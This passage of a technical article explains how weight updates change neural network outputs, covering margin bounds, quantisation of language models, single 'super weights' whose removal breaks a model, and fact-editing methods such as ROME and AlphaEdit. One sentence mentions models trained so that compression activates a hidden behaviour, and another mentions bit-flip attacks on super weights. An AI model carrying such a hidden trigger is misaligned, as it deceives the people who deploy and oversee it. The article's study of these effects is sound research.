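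The same argument is well known for changes in a network's input. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes how Tsuzuku and colleagues used it in 2018 to train classifiers, adjusting the margins based on the size of the input change they wanted the classifiers to withstand.

The theorem covers updates to any number of layers, but L must be valid for every set of weights the update could reach. Evans and Tanner estimate L only at the original weights, as the largest singular value of the Jacobian there. They use power iteration, which repeatedly applies the Jacobian and its transpose to a trial direction until it converges to the most sensitive direction. For one image classified by ResNet18, a common image classifier, the estimate was about 564 and the margin was 2.55. If 564 were a valid value of L, no update with norm below about 0.0032 could change the predicted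 class.

But this estimate can fail when a unit switches, as in the worked network. Suppose that network has a second class whose logit is always 5. The first class has a logit of 1, so the network chooses the second with a margin of 4. Four calculations of the smallest update to W₁ that removes this margin give very different results:

| Method | Norm of the update |
|---|---|
| Exact minimum | 0.099 |
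| Margin bound, with L from the product of spectral norms | 0.020 |
| Margin bound, with L from the Jacobian | 2 |
| Inverse replaced by the Jacobian's pseudoinverse | 2.83 |

The product of spectral norms gives a safe limit, but it is only about one fifth of the true value. The two Jacobian methods give values at least 20 times too large.

### A test on five layers

Evans and Tanner tested the one-layer formula on a five-layer network with leaky ReLU, trained to sort points in a plane into four classes. For one input, they chose target logits just past the tie between the correct class and the runner-up, lowering the correct class's logit and raising the runner-up's by equal amounts. They calculated the smallest update to each layer that would produce this target.

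They also trained one layer at a time so that the network would predict the runner-up class, with a penalty of λ times the squared norm of the update. The table shows the norm of each trained update, with the resulting margin in brackets. A negative margin means the predicted class changed.

| Layer | Calculated minimum | λ = 200 | λ = 100 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.421 | 0.022 (5.48) | 0.043 (5.29) | 0.566 (−1.75) |
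| 2 | 0.198 | 0.074 (3.18) | 0.126 (1.53) | 0.654 (−15.17) |
| 3 | 0.151 | 0.087 (2.42) | 0.130 (0.80) | 0.264 (−4.25) |
| 4 | 0.104 | 0.090 (0.76) | 0.110 (−0.32) | 0.195 (−4.93) |
| 5 | 0.105 | 0.091 (0.73) | 0.112 (−0.40) | 0.406 (−14.17) |

No update below the calculated minimum changed the class, and every update above it did. The agreement is closest in layers 4 and 5, where updates about 6% above the minimum changed the class. A straight line between the results for λ = 200 and λ = 100 reaches a margin of zero at 0.104 in layer 4 and 0.105 in layer 5, the same as the calculated minimums.

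The evidence is weaker for the first three layers, because none of their trained updates came as close to the minimum. In layer 2, a line through the two unsuccessful updates reaches zero margin at about 0.174, below the calculated 0.198. This is a rough extrapolation, but an update that small would not contradict the theorem, because the calculated value applies to one particular set of target logits, while training could use any logits that put the runner-up first. Some of these may require a smaller change to layer 2.

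### Spreading the change across layers

Evans and Tanner found no closed formula for the smallest update to several layers. They prove that allowing more layers to change never increases the minimum, since the additional layers can stay as they are.

If ten layers affect the required output change equally strongly, then to first order each needs to change only a tenth as much as a single layer would alone. The norm of the combined update is 1/√10, or about 32%, of the single-layer norm. To prevent the output change, a limit on each layer's update must therefore be much stricter when all the layers can change together.

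To test this, they trained a ten-layer linear network on 1,000 points from the same four-class problem. They then changed the label of one point and retrained the network with a penalty on the distance from the original weights. In one series, only layer k could change, and in the other, layers 1 to k could.

When layers 1 to k changed together, the norm of the update fell as k increased. When only one layer changed, the norm was largest in layer 1, dropped sharply in layer 2, rose gradually through the later hidden layers and fell again in the last layer. Evans and Tanner attribute the differences in the first and last layers to the sizes of those layers. They say the gradual rise occurs partly because the required change depends increasingly on directions that the network transmits weakly.

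The margin bound followed the same pattern for single layers, and no retrained update was smaller than the bound. But this doesn't test the theorem, because the bound's constant is valid for a linear network, so a violation is impossible. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) makes the same objection to similar checks on changed images. The experiment does show how close the bound comes to the updates that training finds, though some of the gap may arise because retraining also had to fit the other 999 labels, which the bound ignores.

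Evans and Tanner conclude that the exact formula and the Lipschitz bound give results of the same order. In the linear network, the two agree partly because they multiplied the later weight matrices together before taking the spectral norm, which accounts for cancellation between layers. The resulting constant is not valid for every 1-Lipschitz nonlinear function, although they present it as if it were. In the earlier two-unit ReLU network that computes |x|, the two weight matrices multiply to zero, so the formula would give L = 0 even though the output moves as far as the input does. A valid bound for a ReLU network requires the product of the separate norms or one of the tighter methods that account for ReLU.

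### Other inputs

The formula controls only the inputs included in R. The smallest update for one input also changes the layer's output for every other input whose activation is not perpendicular to h, and the theorem sets no limit on how many other answers change.

To keep every prediction on a test set unchanged, we can calculate the margin bound for each input and use the smallest. A few uncertain predictions may then determine the limit for the whole set. If only the last layer changes, the limit is about 0.00014 for an input with a margin of 0.01 and an activation of length 50, and about 0.07 for an input with a margin of 5 and the same activation length.

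A weight change can exceed the limit without changing any prediction. Adding the same vector to every row of the last matrix leaves all margins unchanged, however large the vector is, and random errors usually affect the outputs much less than an aligned update of the same norm. Evans and Tanner apply their results to compression, including cases where someone has trained a model so that compressing it activates a hidden behaviour.

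## Compressed language models: rounding every weight and removing one

Evans and Tanner's minimum applies to an update designed to change one prediction. Compression changes nearly every weight without targeting a particular prediction, and its effect on accuracy is often small. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) rounded the weight matrices in all 64 blocks of the language model Qwen3-32B to 4 bits per weight. The model's average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by 0.43 percentage points.

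But changing a single weight can ruin a model. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of Llama-7B's roughly 7 billion weights to zero. The model's average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, and it wrote gibberish.

### Random and aligned updates

If a layer receives an activation h and its update ΔW has Frobenius norm ε, the layer's output shifts by at most ε‖h‖. The shift reaches this length when ΔW has rank one and acts along h, as in the minimal-update formula.

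Now suppose instead that ΔW has m rows and that its entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ². As in Nagarajan and Kolter's analysis of random noise, each entry of ΔW h has variance σ²‖h‖². The mean squared length of the shift is therefore mσ²‖h‖², a formula that Guo (2026), in *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?*, uses for random rounding errors. Since ΔW has mn entries, ε² is about mnσ², and the shift has a typical length of

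ε‖h‖ / √n.

For n = 4,096, this is 64 times shorter than the shift from an aligned update of the same norm.

The rounded matrices in Qwen3-32B have a cosine similarity of about 0.9955 with the originals, so rounding changes the weights by about 9.5% of their Frobenius norm. If a layer stretches its input h by a typical amount, its output has length ‖W‖_F ‖h‖/√n, where ‖W‖_F is the Frobenius norm of its weights and n is the number of inputs. A random update of 9.5% shifts this output by about 9.5% of its length. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, an update of the same norm aligned with h shifts the output by about six times its length.

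If weights are spread evenly over a range and the grid includes both ends, rounding to b bits gives a relative change of 1/(2^b − 1), which is 6.7% for 4 bits, 14% for 3 bits and 33% for 2 bits. Real weights cluster near zero, so the same grid usually gives a larger relative change.

Ordinary rounding is deterministic, so its errors resemble random ones only if they have no systematic relation to the activations. Subtractive dither adds a random number to each weight before rounding and subtracts it afterwards. This makes the errors independent of the weights, as long as no weight falls outside the grid. *Layerwise Error Attribution for Fast and Robust Mixed-Precision Post-Training Quantization* (2026) distinguishes such probabilistic analyses from bounds based on worst-case norms, which also cover aligned updates.

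### Matching a layer's output

Rounding each weight to the nearest grid value minimises the change in the weights, but not necessarily the change in the layer's output. Layer-wise quantisation minimises the output change on sample text, called calibration data. If the columns of X are the activations that the layer receives on this text, the method looks for quantised weights Ŵ that make

‖WX − ŴX‖_F

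as small as possible. Frantar, Ashkboos and Hoefler (2022), in *GPTQ*, developed a version fast enough for models with 175 billion weights. It compressed such a model to 3 or 4 bits per weight in about four GPU hours, with what they describe as negligible loss of accuracy.

GPTQ rounds the weights in each row one after another and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the errors already made. For example, suppose a row has weights (0.4, 0.4), the grid contains only whole numbers, and the calibration activation is (1, 1). The original output is 0.8. Rounding each weight to the nearest value gives (0, 0) and an output of 0. GPTQ instead rounds the first weight to 0 and adds its error of 0.4 to the second, which becomes 0.8 and rounds to 1. The output is then 1, which is much closer to 0.8, although the weights have moved a Euclidean distance of 0.72 instead of 0.57.

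This advantage depends on the calibration data. For the activation (1, −1), the original row and the weights (0, 0) both give 0, but the weights (0, 1) give −1.

### Errors inherited from earlier layers

In a quantised model, every layer after the first changed one receives shifted activations X̂ instead of the original activations X. The usual layer-wise methods minimise ‖WX̂ − ŴX̂‖_F, where W is the layer's original weights and Ŵ its quantised weights. Even an exact match leaves the shift from earlier layers uncorrected, because the target WX̂ is computed from the shifted activations.

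Arai and Ichikawa (2025), in *Quantization Error Propagation*, report that quantisation error grows roughly exponentially across layers and that this growth causes the most damage at low bit widths. Their method, QEP, changes the target to WX, the original layer's output for the original input. Before rounding, it replaces W with

W + α W(X − X̂) X̂ᵀ(X̂X̂ᵀ)⁻¹,

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. With α = 1, the added term is the minimal-update formula again: it is the smallest weight change that best restores the original outputs on the calibration data.

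The correction doesn't always help, and it made some of Arai and Ichikawa's own 2-bit results worse. Guo shows why this can happen even in a chain of two weights. Suppose both weights and the input are 1, so the correct output is 1. Rounding lowers the first weight by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1. Without correction, the two errors nearly cancel, and the output is 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99. QEP raises the second weight to 1/0.9, or about 1.11, before rounding it, to make up for the first error. Rounding then adds the same 0.1, and the output is 0.9 × 1.21, or about 1.09, so the correction increases the output error from 0.01 to 0.09.

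Counterexamples of this kind refute a guarantee published with QEP that, for the same rounding errors, the corrected network would never do worse than the uncorrected one. Guo proves a weaker result for linear networks of any depth. If the rounding errors average zero whatever came before and the correction doesn't change their variance, correcting with a strength fixed in advance never increases the mean squared output error on the calibration data. For the chain of two weights with small rounding errors of variance σ², the mean squared output error falls from about 2σ² without correction to about 1.25σ² at half strength and σ² at full strength.

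The result does not extend to ReLU networks in general, because units may switch on or off and the correction can move error from inputs where a unit is off to inputs where it is on. The result can also fail at 2 bits, which allow only four grid levels, even when each layer gets the best possible grid values. In 4-bit tests on two language models with 8 billion weights each, half-strength correction did better on every text than no correction. But reducing the whole network's loss on the calibration text did not reliably reduce it on new text.

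### Growth with depth

The worst case for Qwen3-32B is far larger than the shift Chen and colleagues measured. If we count each of its 64 blocks as one layer with a relative change of 9.5%, the deep relative trust expression gives 1.095⁶⁴ − 1, or about 330. The measured shift in the last block's output was about 0.15 times the activation's length in one set of measurements and about 0.245 times when averaged over three data sets.

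Part of the difference comes from the way shifts add up. Let Δh be the shift that a block inherits and Δu the shift in what the block adds to the residual stream. The squared length of the new shift is

‖Δh‖² + ‖Δu‖² + 2 Δh·Δu.

The last term is zero if the two shifts are perpendicular, and independent random shifts in thousands of dimensions nearly are. The sum of 64 perpendicular shifts of equal length is only 8 times as long as one of them.

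In practice, each block also responds to the shift from earlier blocks, so later blocks tend to add larger shifts. In a version of Qwen3-32B with random weights, the length of the shift grew approximately as the 0.8 power of depth, a factor of 28 over 64 blocks.

The random model's final shift was 5.5 times as long as the trained model's, although rounding changed both sets of weights by nearly the same proportion. Chen and colleagues found that Δu in the trained model tends to point against Δh. For example, if the shifts have lengths 3 and 4 and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.25, their sum has length 4.4, compared with 5 if they were perpendicular. Over the first 48 blocks of Qwen3-32B, this effect cancelled 50.2% of the squared length that the new shifts would otherwise have added. In the random model, the last term was at most 0.16% of ‖Δu‖² in any block.

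Removing this cancellation, by turning Δu perpendicular to Δh in blocks 17 to 48 without changing its length, made the final relative shift 2.94 times as large. Nearly all of the cancellation came from the blocks' response to their shifted input, and less than 0.1% from the direct effect of the rounded weights. Trained blocks therefore partly correct the shifts that reach them, and bounds based only on norms do not account for this correction.

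These averages leave out about 0.28% of token positions, or roughly three in every 1,000, where the activation's length changed greatly and the cancellation no longer kept the two models close. Some of these positions led to output failures.

Depth affects the error differently when layers are quantised one at a time, because the later layers add no new rounding errors. *Effective Interplay between Sparsity and Quantization* (2024) tested this on the language model OPT-2.7b and found that a large relative error stayed at about the same level through all the later layers.

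### From the last activation to the next token

The effect of rounding shrinks further at the output. In Qwen3-32B, rounding rotated the activation that enters the last layer by about 12.5° on average and changed its length little. Each token's logit is the dot product of this activation and that token's row of weights, so it depends on the angle between them. This angle changed by 0.159° on average, 78.6 times less than the rotation.

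Chen and colleagues derive the ratio by assuming that the activation rotates in a random direction. An activation with d entries then rotates about √(π(d − 1)/2) times as much as its angle to any fixed row changes. For Qwen3-32B, where d is 5,120, the predicted factor is 89.7. Like the factor of 64 for a random update, it grows with the square root of the dimension. If the activation instead rotated straight towards one token's row, its angle to that row would change by the full rotation.

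Even these small shifts changed the most likely token at 8.3% to 12.7% of positions, depending on the text. The KL divergence between the old and new token distributions ranged from 0.045 to 0.090 nats. Results on Winogrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, fell by 2.4 percentage points, which can't be seen from the benchmark average. No other benchmark moved by more than half a point.

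### The super weight

The single weight that Yu and colleagues removed, which they call a super weight, is in the down-projection of Llama-7B's third block. This matrix writes the result of the block's gated product to the residual stream. The weight multiplies entry 7003 of the matrix's input and contributes to entry 3968 of its output.

Setting a weight w to zero is an update with one nonzero entry, so it has rank one. It shifts one output entry by |w||h_k|, where h_k is the input entry that w multiplies. If the down-projection's 11,008 inputs were all equal in magnitude, |h_k| would be about ‖h‖/105, but the gated product in this block produces an unusually large value at entry 7003. The closer |h_k| is to ‖h‖, the closer the removal is to an aligned update.

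Multiplying the large input by the super weight creates a very large entry in the residual stream, which Yu and colleagues call a super activation. The residual connections carry it through the rest of the network at the same position and with the same size, whatever the prompt. Removing the super weight reduces the super activation by 75%.

For comparison, Yu and colleagues also removed 7,000 other weights with the largest absolute values, some of them larger than the super weight. Separately, they removed the super weight but restored the super activation where it first appears. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks and perplexity on two collections of text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a model that assigned equal probability to each of 100 possible tokens would have a perplexity of 100.

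| Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity, WikiText-2 | Perplexity, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1% | 5.67 | 7.08 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.2% | 6.08 | 7.57 |
| Super weight removed | 35.1% | 1,211 | 764 |
| Super weight removed, super activation restored | 50.1% | 721 | 476 |

Perplexity on WikiText-2 rose about 214-fold, compared with the three orders of magnitude stated in the paper's abstract. Accuracy fell most on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 73.5% to 0.5%.

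The super activation accounts for only part of the lost accuracy. Yu and colleagues estimate that restoring it recovers about 42% of the loss, but this may be too high. On two of the seven benchmarks, the restored score matches the original model's to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error. On the other five, the recovery is about 31%.

Removing the super weight shifts the model's probability from meaningful words to very common tokens. Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%. After the removal, the most likely next token is "the", at 9.0%.

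Normalisation is one way a single entry can affect all the others. Suppose an activation has one entry of 1,000 and 4,095 entries of size 1. Its length is about 1,002, and RMSNorm divides every entry by a number proportional to this length. If the large entry falls by 75%, to 250, the length falls to about 258, and the other entries come out of the normalisation about 3.9 times as large as before. The unchanged weights in later layers then receive a very different input, even though the update changed only one entry of the activation.

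The effect also depends on the direction of the change. Yu and colleagues multiplied super weights by factors from 0 to 3 and found that moderate increases slightly improved accuracy.

Rounding a super weight does much less harm than removing it, because rounding moves it by at most half a grid step. In the scheme Yu and colleagues use, the grid for each block runs from the smallest weight to the largest, so it represents those two exactly. But a super weight widens the grid's steps, so the other weights in the block are rounded more coarsely. If most weights lie between −0.05 and 0.05, a 4-bit grid over that range has steps of about 0.007. Adding one weight of 1 to the block raises the step to 0.07, and the weights in that range must then round to −0.05 or 0.02. Yu and colleagues avoid this by setting the super weight aside, clipping the other extreme weights, rounding the block and then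 putting the super weight back. This lets simple rounding work with much larger blocks.

Attackers who can flip bits in a computer's memory might exploit such weights. Wesel (2025) suggests in *language models are getting harder to kill* that changing a single bit from 1 to 0 may be enough to disable a chatbot.

### Super weights in other models

To find super weights, Yu and colleagues run one prompt and look for a down-projection with a very large entry in both its input and its output. The positions of these two entries identify the weight. Most of the models they examined had at most three super weights, and Phi-3-mini had the most, with six. They were usually in early blocks, though the published list includes one in block 24 of OLMo-7B. Two models fine-tuned to follow instructions had super weights at the same positions as the original models.

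In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) checked whether the position depends on the prompt. In OLMo-1B, the same nine positions produced the largest activations in all 1,000 text samples. They also set known super weights to zero in five models, and all five broke down. Removing two weights raised perplexity from 13.1 to 47,951 in OLMo-1B and from 9.6 to 42,024 in OLMo-7B. In Mistral-7B, removing one weight made perplexity too large to measure.

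In five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B, Subramanian and colleagues removed the two largest down-projection weights instead. This had no measurable effect, so the largest weights in these models are not super weights. They conclude that the phenomenon does not apply to all language models, but the test does not establish that. Removing 7,000 large weights from Llama-7B also did little damage, even though that model has a super weight. A search for large activations might still find one in these five models.

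A weight's size is also a poor predictor of how training it will affect the model. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the largest 100 to 8,192 weights of OLMo-1B, accuracy on a four-choice science test fell from 60.7% to about 25%, the same as guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen down-projection weights instead raised accuracy from 60.7% to 64.2%, although this comparison comes from a single run.

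The very large activations appear hard to eliminate by changing a model's architecture. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), models with 160 million and 290 million weights had a separate, protected channel for the information used to predict the next token. Training recreated the large activation inside that channel, and pressure to keep the channel sparse made the activation larger.

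Related weak points exist in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many smaller subnetworks, called experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts are crucial in many openly available models of this type. In such models, an average over all experts is a poor predictor of the effect of compressing or removing a particular one.

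## Editing single facts in a language model

Removing Llama-7B's super weight is a rank-one update to a down-projection matrix, and it breaks the model. Fact editing also applies rank-one updates to down-projection matrices, but each edit is meant to change only one answer.

### A matrix as a store of keys and values

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), an early method that treats a down-projection matrix W as a memory. The activation k that enters the matrix is a key, and the output Wk, which the block adds to the residual stream, is the value stored under that key. Any linear layer fits this description, and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to a language model that is not a transformer.

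Suppose we want a model to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Rome". ROME works in three steps:

1. Run the prompt and record the activation that enters W at the last token of the subject, "Tower". This is the key k*.
2. Keep all weights fixed and use gradient descent to find an output v* at that position that makes the model answer "Rome".
3. Change W so that it maps k* to v*.

Let d = v* − Wk* be the required shift. The smallest update that produces it is Evans and Tanner's d k*ᵀ/‖k*‖², but that formula ignores the other keys the matrix receives. ROME instead minimises the sum of the squared shifts over a sample of other keys. If these keys are the columns of K, and C = KKᵀ, the solution is

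ΔW = d (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k*).

For example, suppose a matrix has one output, and an edit must shift that output by 1 for the key (1, 1). The other two keys are (3, 0) and (0, 1). The update with the smallest norm is (0.5, 0.5), which shifts the outputs for the other keys by 1.5 and 0.5. ROME's update is (0.1, 0.9), which shifts them by 0.3 and 0.9. ROME's update has a larger norm, but it reduces the sum of the squared shifts from 2.5 to 0.9.

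*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) extended the method to many facts at once, under the name MEMIT. Let the columns of K₁ be the new keys and the columns of M the values they should have. The update, in the notation of *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), is

ΔW = (M − WK₁) K₁ᵀ (C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

This derivation usually assumes that the original W is already the least-squares solution for the old facts, as *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) describes. The assumption is unnecessary if the aim is only to preserve W's current outputs on the old keys. The same formula then minimises the squared errors on the new facts plus the squared changes in those outputs.

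Because MEMIT balances these two aims, it usually does not reach the new values exactly. For a single fact, it produces a fraction s/(1 + s) of the required shift, where s = k*ᵀC⁻¹k*. In the example, s is 1.11 and the fraction is 53%. MEMIT therefore edits several consecutive layers and gives each one a share of the remaining gap. It recomputes the keys after every layer because editing one layer shifts the activations of all later ones, as *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out.

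### Why one edited matrix affects other answers

ROME's update also acts on every other key k, and shifts that key's output by

d × (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k) / (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k*).

The shift always points along d, and it is zero only if the numerator is zero. The least-squares method limits the total squared shift over the sampled keys, but not the shift for any particular key. In the example, the output for (0, 1) still moves by 0.9. The output for (0, 10), a key outside the sample, would move by 9.

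The fixed layers then pass the shift on and change its direction. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay*, measured this while using MEMIT to make 2,000 edits to layers 4 to 8 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They compared the shift added at each layer with the shift it caused at layer 8. The cosine of the angle between the two was 0.72 for layer 7 and 0.34 for layer 4. About 88% of the squared length of the shift that reached layer 8 from layer 4 was therefore perpendicular to the shift added at layer 4.

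An edit can also miss inputs it should affect. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* notes that "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits. The two sentences have different subjects, so they have different keys.

How much an edit appears to change a model's other outputs depends on the test. In the original ROME experiments, the language model GPT-J always produced the new fact after ordinary fine-tuning, but it gave wrong answers to nearly 90% of prompts about similar subjects. It did much better on such prompts after a ROME edit. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) also compared the generated text token by token. After one ROME edit, only 2.8% of answers to unrelated questions were exactly the same as before. After an edit with AlphaEdit, a later method that restricts the update,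 20.7% were.

### Relative change in weak directions

Ren and colleagues propose an explanation for the damage that edits cause. They ran 100,000 prompts through a model, recorded the output of each down-projection and subtracted the average. A singular value decomposition of these n outputs gives a set of perpendicular directions u_k, each with a singular value σ_k. The typical size of the output along u_k is σ_k/√n. If an edit shifts the output by c_k along that direction, its relative change is

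R_k = √n |c_k| / σ_k.

The table gives their measurements for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose down-projections have 4,096 outputs. The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest. The effective rank estimates how many directions the outputs use.

| Layer | Largest singular value | Smallest | Condition number | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 194.1 | 3.38 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.74 × 10⁷ | 3,249 |
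| 10 | 302.6 | 7.55 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.01 × 10⁷ | 3,099 |
| 15 | 504.9 | 1.20 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.19 × 10⁶ | 3,177 |
| 20 | 537.5 | 7.16 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.50 × 10⁷ | 3,258 |
| 25 | 618.7 | 9.48 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.53 × 10⁷ | 3,260 |
| 30 | 4,922.3 | 3.85 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.28 × 10⁸ | 2,066 |
| 31 | 13,003.3 | 3.05 × 10⁻³ | 4.26 × 10⁶ | 1,023 |

In layer 10, the typical output is about 0.96 along the strongest direction and 0.000000024 along the weakest. A shift of 0.001 is therefore about 0.1% of the typical output along the strongest direction and about 42,000 times the typical output along the weakest. Ren and colleagues call this uneven spread dimensional collapse. They argue that edits distort the weak directions and that the distortion spreads through later layers. If successive edits shift the output the same way along a weak direction, R_k grows in proportion to the number of edits.

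The smallest singular values may be unreliable. Calculations with 32-bit numbers resolve singular values only down to about 10⁻⁷ of the largest, and five of the seven values in the table are below that level. Ren and colleagues do not say what precision they used.

### Results after many edits

Ren and colleagues edited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one fact at a time, using questions from the ZsRE data set. The next table shows how often the model gave the new answer to the edited questions. Unlike the other methods, MEND uses a separately trained network to produce the weight updates.

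| Edits | 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 500 | 1,000 | Full data set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 83% | 83% | 83% | 83% | 80% | 74% | 69% |
| MEMIT | 79% | 74% | 73% | 75% | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| ROME | 80% | 73% | 43% | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| MEND | 18% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

To measure the damage to reasoning, they edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning. Its average score on five mathematics benchmarks was 53.5% before editing, 50.7% after ten ROME edits and zero after 100. On three broader tests of science and general knowledge, its average fell from 54.2% to 49.1% after ten edits and to zero after 100.

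AlphaEdit did far less harm: after 100 edits, the two averages were 53.1% and 52.9%. This contradicts the paper's general claim that such methods "consistently damage core LLM capabilities", at least for that number of edits.

The edits themselves worked less well in the reasoning model. One edit was meant to make the model name Dagobert as the father of Eteocles. The model began its reasoning with "Dagobert", but then reasoned against that answer and gave Clovis I instead.

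Ren and colleagues also tested Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), which does not change the weights. It stores the new facts as text and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. The table gives the share of correct answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after all the ZsRE edits.

| Questions | Unedited | AlphaEdit | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited fact | 2.7% | 69.5% | 84.4% |
| Edited fact, reworded | 2.4% | 55.5% | 75.6% |
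| Inferences from the edited fact | 3.7% | 8.6% | 46.4% |
| Unrelated facts | 14.3% | 8.4% | 16.0% |

Combining the two methods measures the harm from editing more directly. With 1,000 facts, SCR answered 46.3% of the inference questions correctly on the original weights, but only 29.5% on weights edited with AlphaEdit. Retrieval with SCR was slower to answer, taking about 1.75 seconds per question compared with 0.83 for AlphaEdit, although AlphaEdit also needed about 14 seconds to make each edit. SCR also changed the wording of more than half of the model's answers to unrelated questions.

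### Do later layers respond to the weak directions?

These results show that repeated editing can ruin a model, but not that weak directions are the cause. A later matrix W′ turns a shift of c_k along u_k into c_k W′u_k, whose length is at most |c_k| ‖W′‖, a bound that does not contain the singular value σ_k. So a tiny shift has little effect, even if R_k is enormous, unless the later layers, including the slopes of their nonlinear functions, strongly amplify that direction. Ren and colleagues also measured each block's output before it joins the residual stream, where other blocks may supply a much larger signal in the same direction.

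They concede much of this. They say that their theorem, which follows directly from the definition of R_k, "concerns relative fragility, not semantic importance", and that a large R_k does not directly imply a failure in behaviour. They describe the framework as a falsifiable hypothesis.

Their evidence that R_k is linked to behaviour is its rank correlation with performance as edits accumulate. The correlation with success on the edited questions was −0.96 for MEMIT and −0.86 for ROME, but only −0.20 for AlphaEdit, which is not statistically significant. Even the strong correlations are weak evidence about what causes the damage, since R_k and the damage both grow with the number of edits.

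Other measurements in the paper count against the explanation. After one edit to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit, R_k was above 1 in at least 99.9% of directions in layers 5 to 30, yet only with AlphaEdit did the model still work after 1,000 edits. With MEND, R_k was above 1 in at most 14 of 4,096 directions in each edited layer, but the model failed within ten edits.

Some of the measured shifts may not come from the edits. For ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, the average length of the shift was the same to two decimal places in layers 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. WISE puts new facts in additional weights. In Llama-2-13B, its shift in layer 30 was about 9.4, nearly the same as for the other three methods, but its shifts in layers 27 and 35 were less than 0.1. A difference between the runs that recorded the original and edited models could produce this pattern.

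The strong directions track the damage better. In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Ren and colleagues scored how well the main directions of the activations before editing lined up with those after, where 1 is perfect alignment. For the ten strongest directions, the score was 0.97 after ten ROME edits, 0.27 after 20 and 0.03 after 50, while the model's success rate was 73%, 43% and 2%. The score for these ten directions was still 0.97 after 1,000 AlphaEdit edits. But for the 2,000 strongest directions, which include many weaker ones, the score was already 0.003 after one AlphaEdit edit, when the model still worked.

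This fits a rival account in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026), which attributes collapse to damage in the dominant singular directions of the weights, on which general abilities depend. Ren and colleagues do not report a direct test of the weak-direction explanation, which would involve removing the part of the shift in the weak directions and checking whether the model recovers.

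### How weights grow over many edits

A simpler explanation is that the edited matrix keeps growing. For the smallest update, with C equal to the identity matrix, each edit changes the squared Frobenius norm of W by exactly

(‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k*‖²,

where v_old and v_new are the values before and after the edit. The matrix grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one. A larger matrix also tends to produce longer values, so if each new value exceeds the old one by a similar factor, the growth compounds. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) predicts exponential growth of the squared norm and finds it in experiments. At 0.5% per edit, for example, 1,000 edits would make the squared norm about 147 times as large and the norm about 12 times as large.

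*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) derives upper limits on the norm that grow more slowly. If the method computes each edit without accounting for earlier ones, the norm grows at most in proportion to the number of edits. If it also penalises changes to previously edited keys, the limit grows only logarithmically. If it solves for all the edits in one batch, the limit does not grow. These results assume that the keys and the required shifts d never exceed a fixed length, which rules out the compounding in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*. Shrinking each update after computing it does not change how fast the limits grow, though it may make the actual norms smaller.

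### Restricting the edits

*Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) prevents this growth by multiplying W by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the outputs without stretching them. The norm and condition number of W therefore stay unchanged after any number of edits. But preserving these quantities does not limit the change in the outputs. For example, multiplying W by minus the identity matrix preserves both but reverses the sign of every output.

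AlphaEdit multiplies each update to a weight matrix by a projection P that removes the directions spanned by a chosen set of inputs, the keys K₀, so that PK₀ = 0. The matrix's outputs for those keys therefore stay exactly the same, however many edits follow.

In practice this guarantee fails, because a large sample of keys has at least a small component in every direction, and only P = 0 would satisfy the condition. As *FisherEdit* (2026) explains, AlphaEdit therefore treats a direction as free if its eigenvalue in K₀K₀ᵀ is below a threshold. In the earlier example, the eigenvalues are 9 and 1, so with a threshold of 2 AlphaEdit can change only the second weight, and its update is (0, 1). This leaves the output for (3, 0) unchanged but moves the output for (0, 1) by 1. The sum of the squared output changes is 1, slightly worse than ROME's 0.9.

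*BetaEdit* (2026) found the same problem in Llama-3-8B, where AlphaEdit's effect on the keys it should preserve grew with the number of edits and often exceeded MEMIT's. The projection also comes from a finite sample, as *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes, so even an exact projection would guarantee nothing about keys outside the sample's span.

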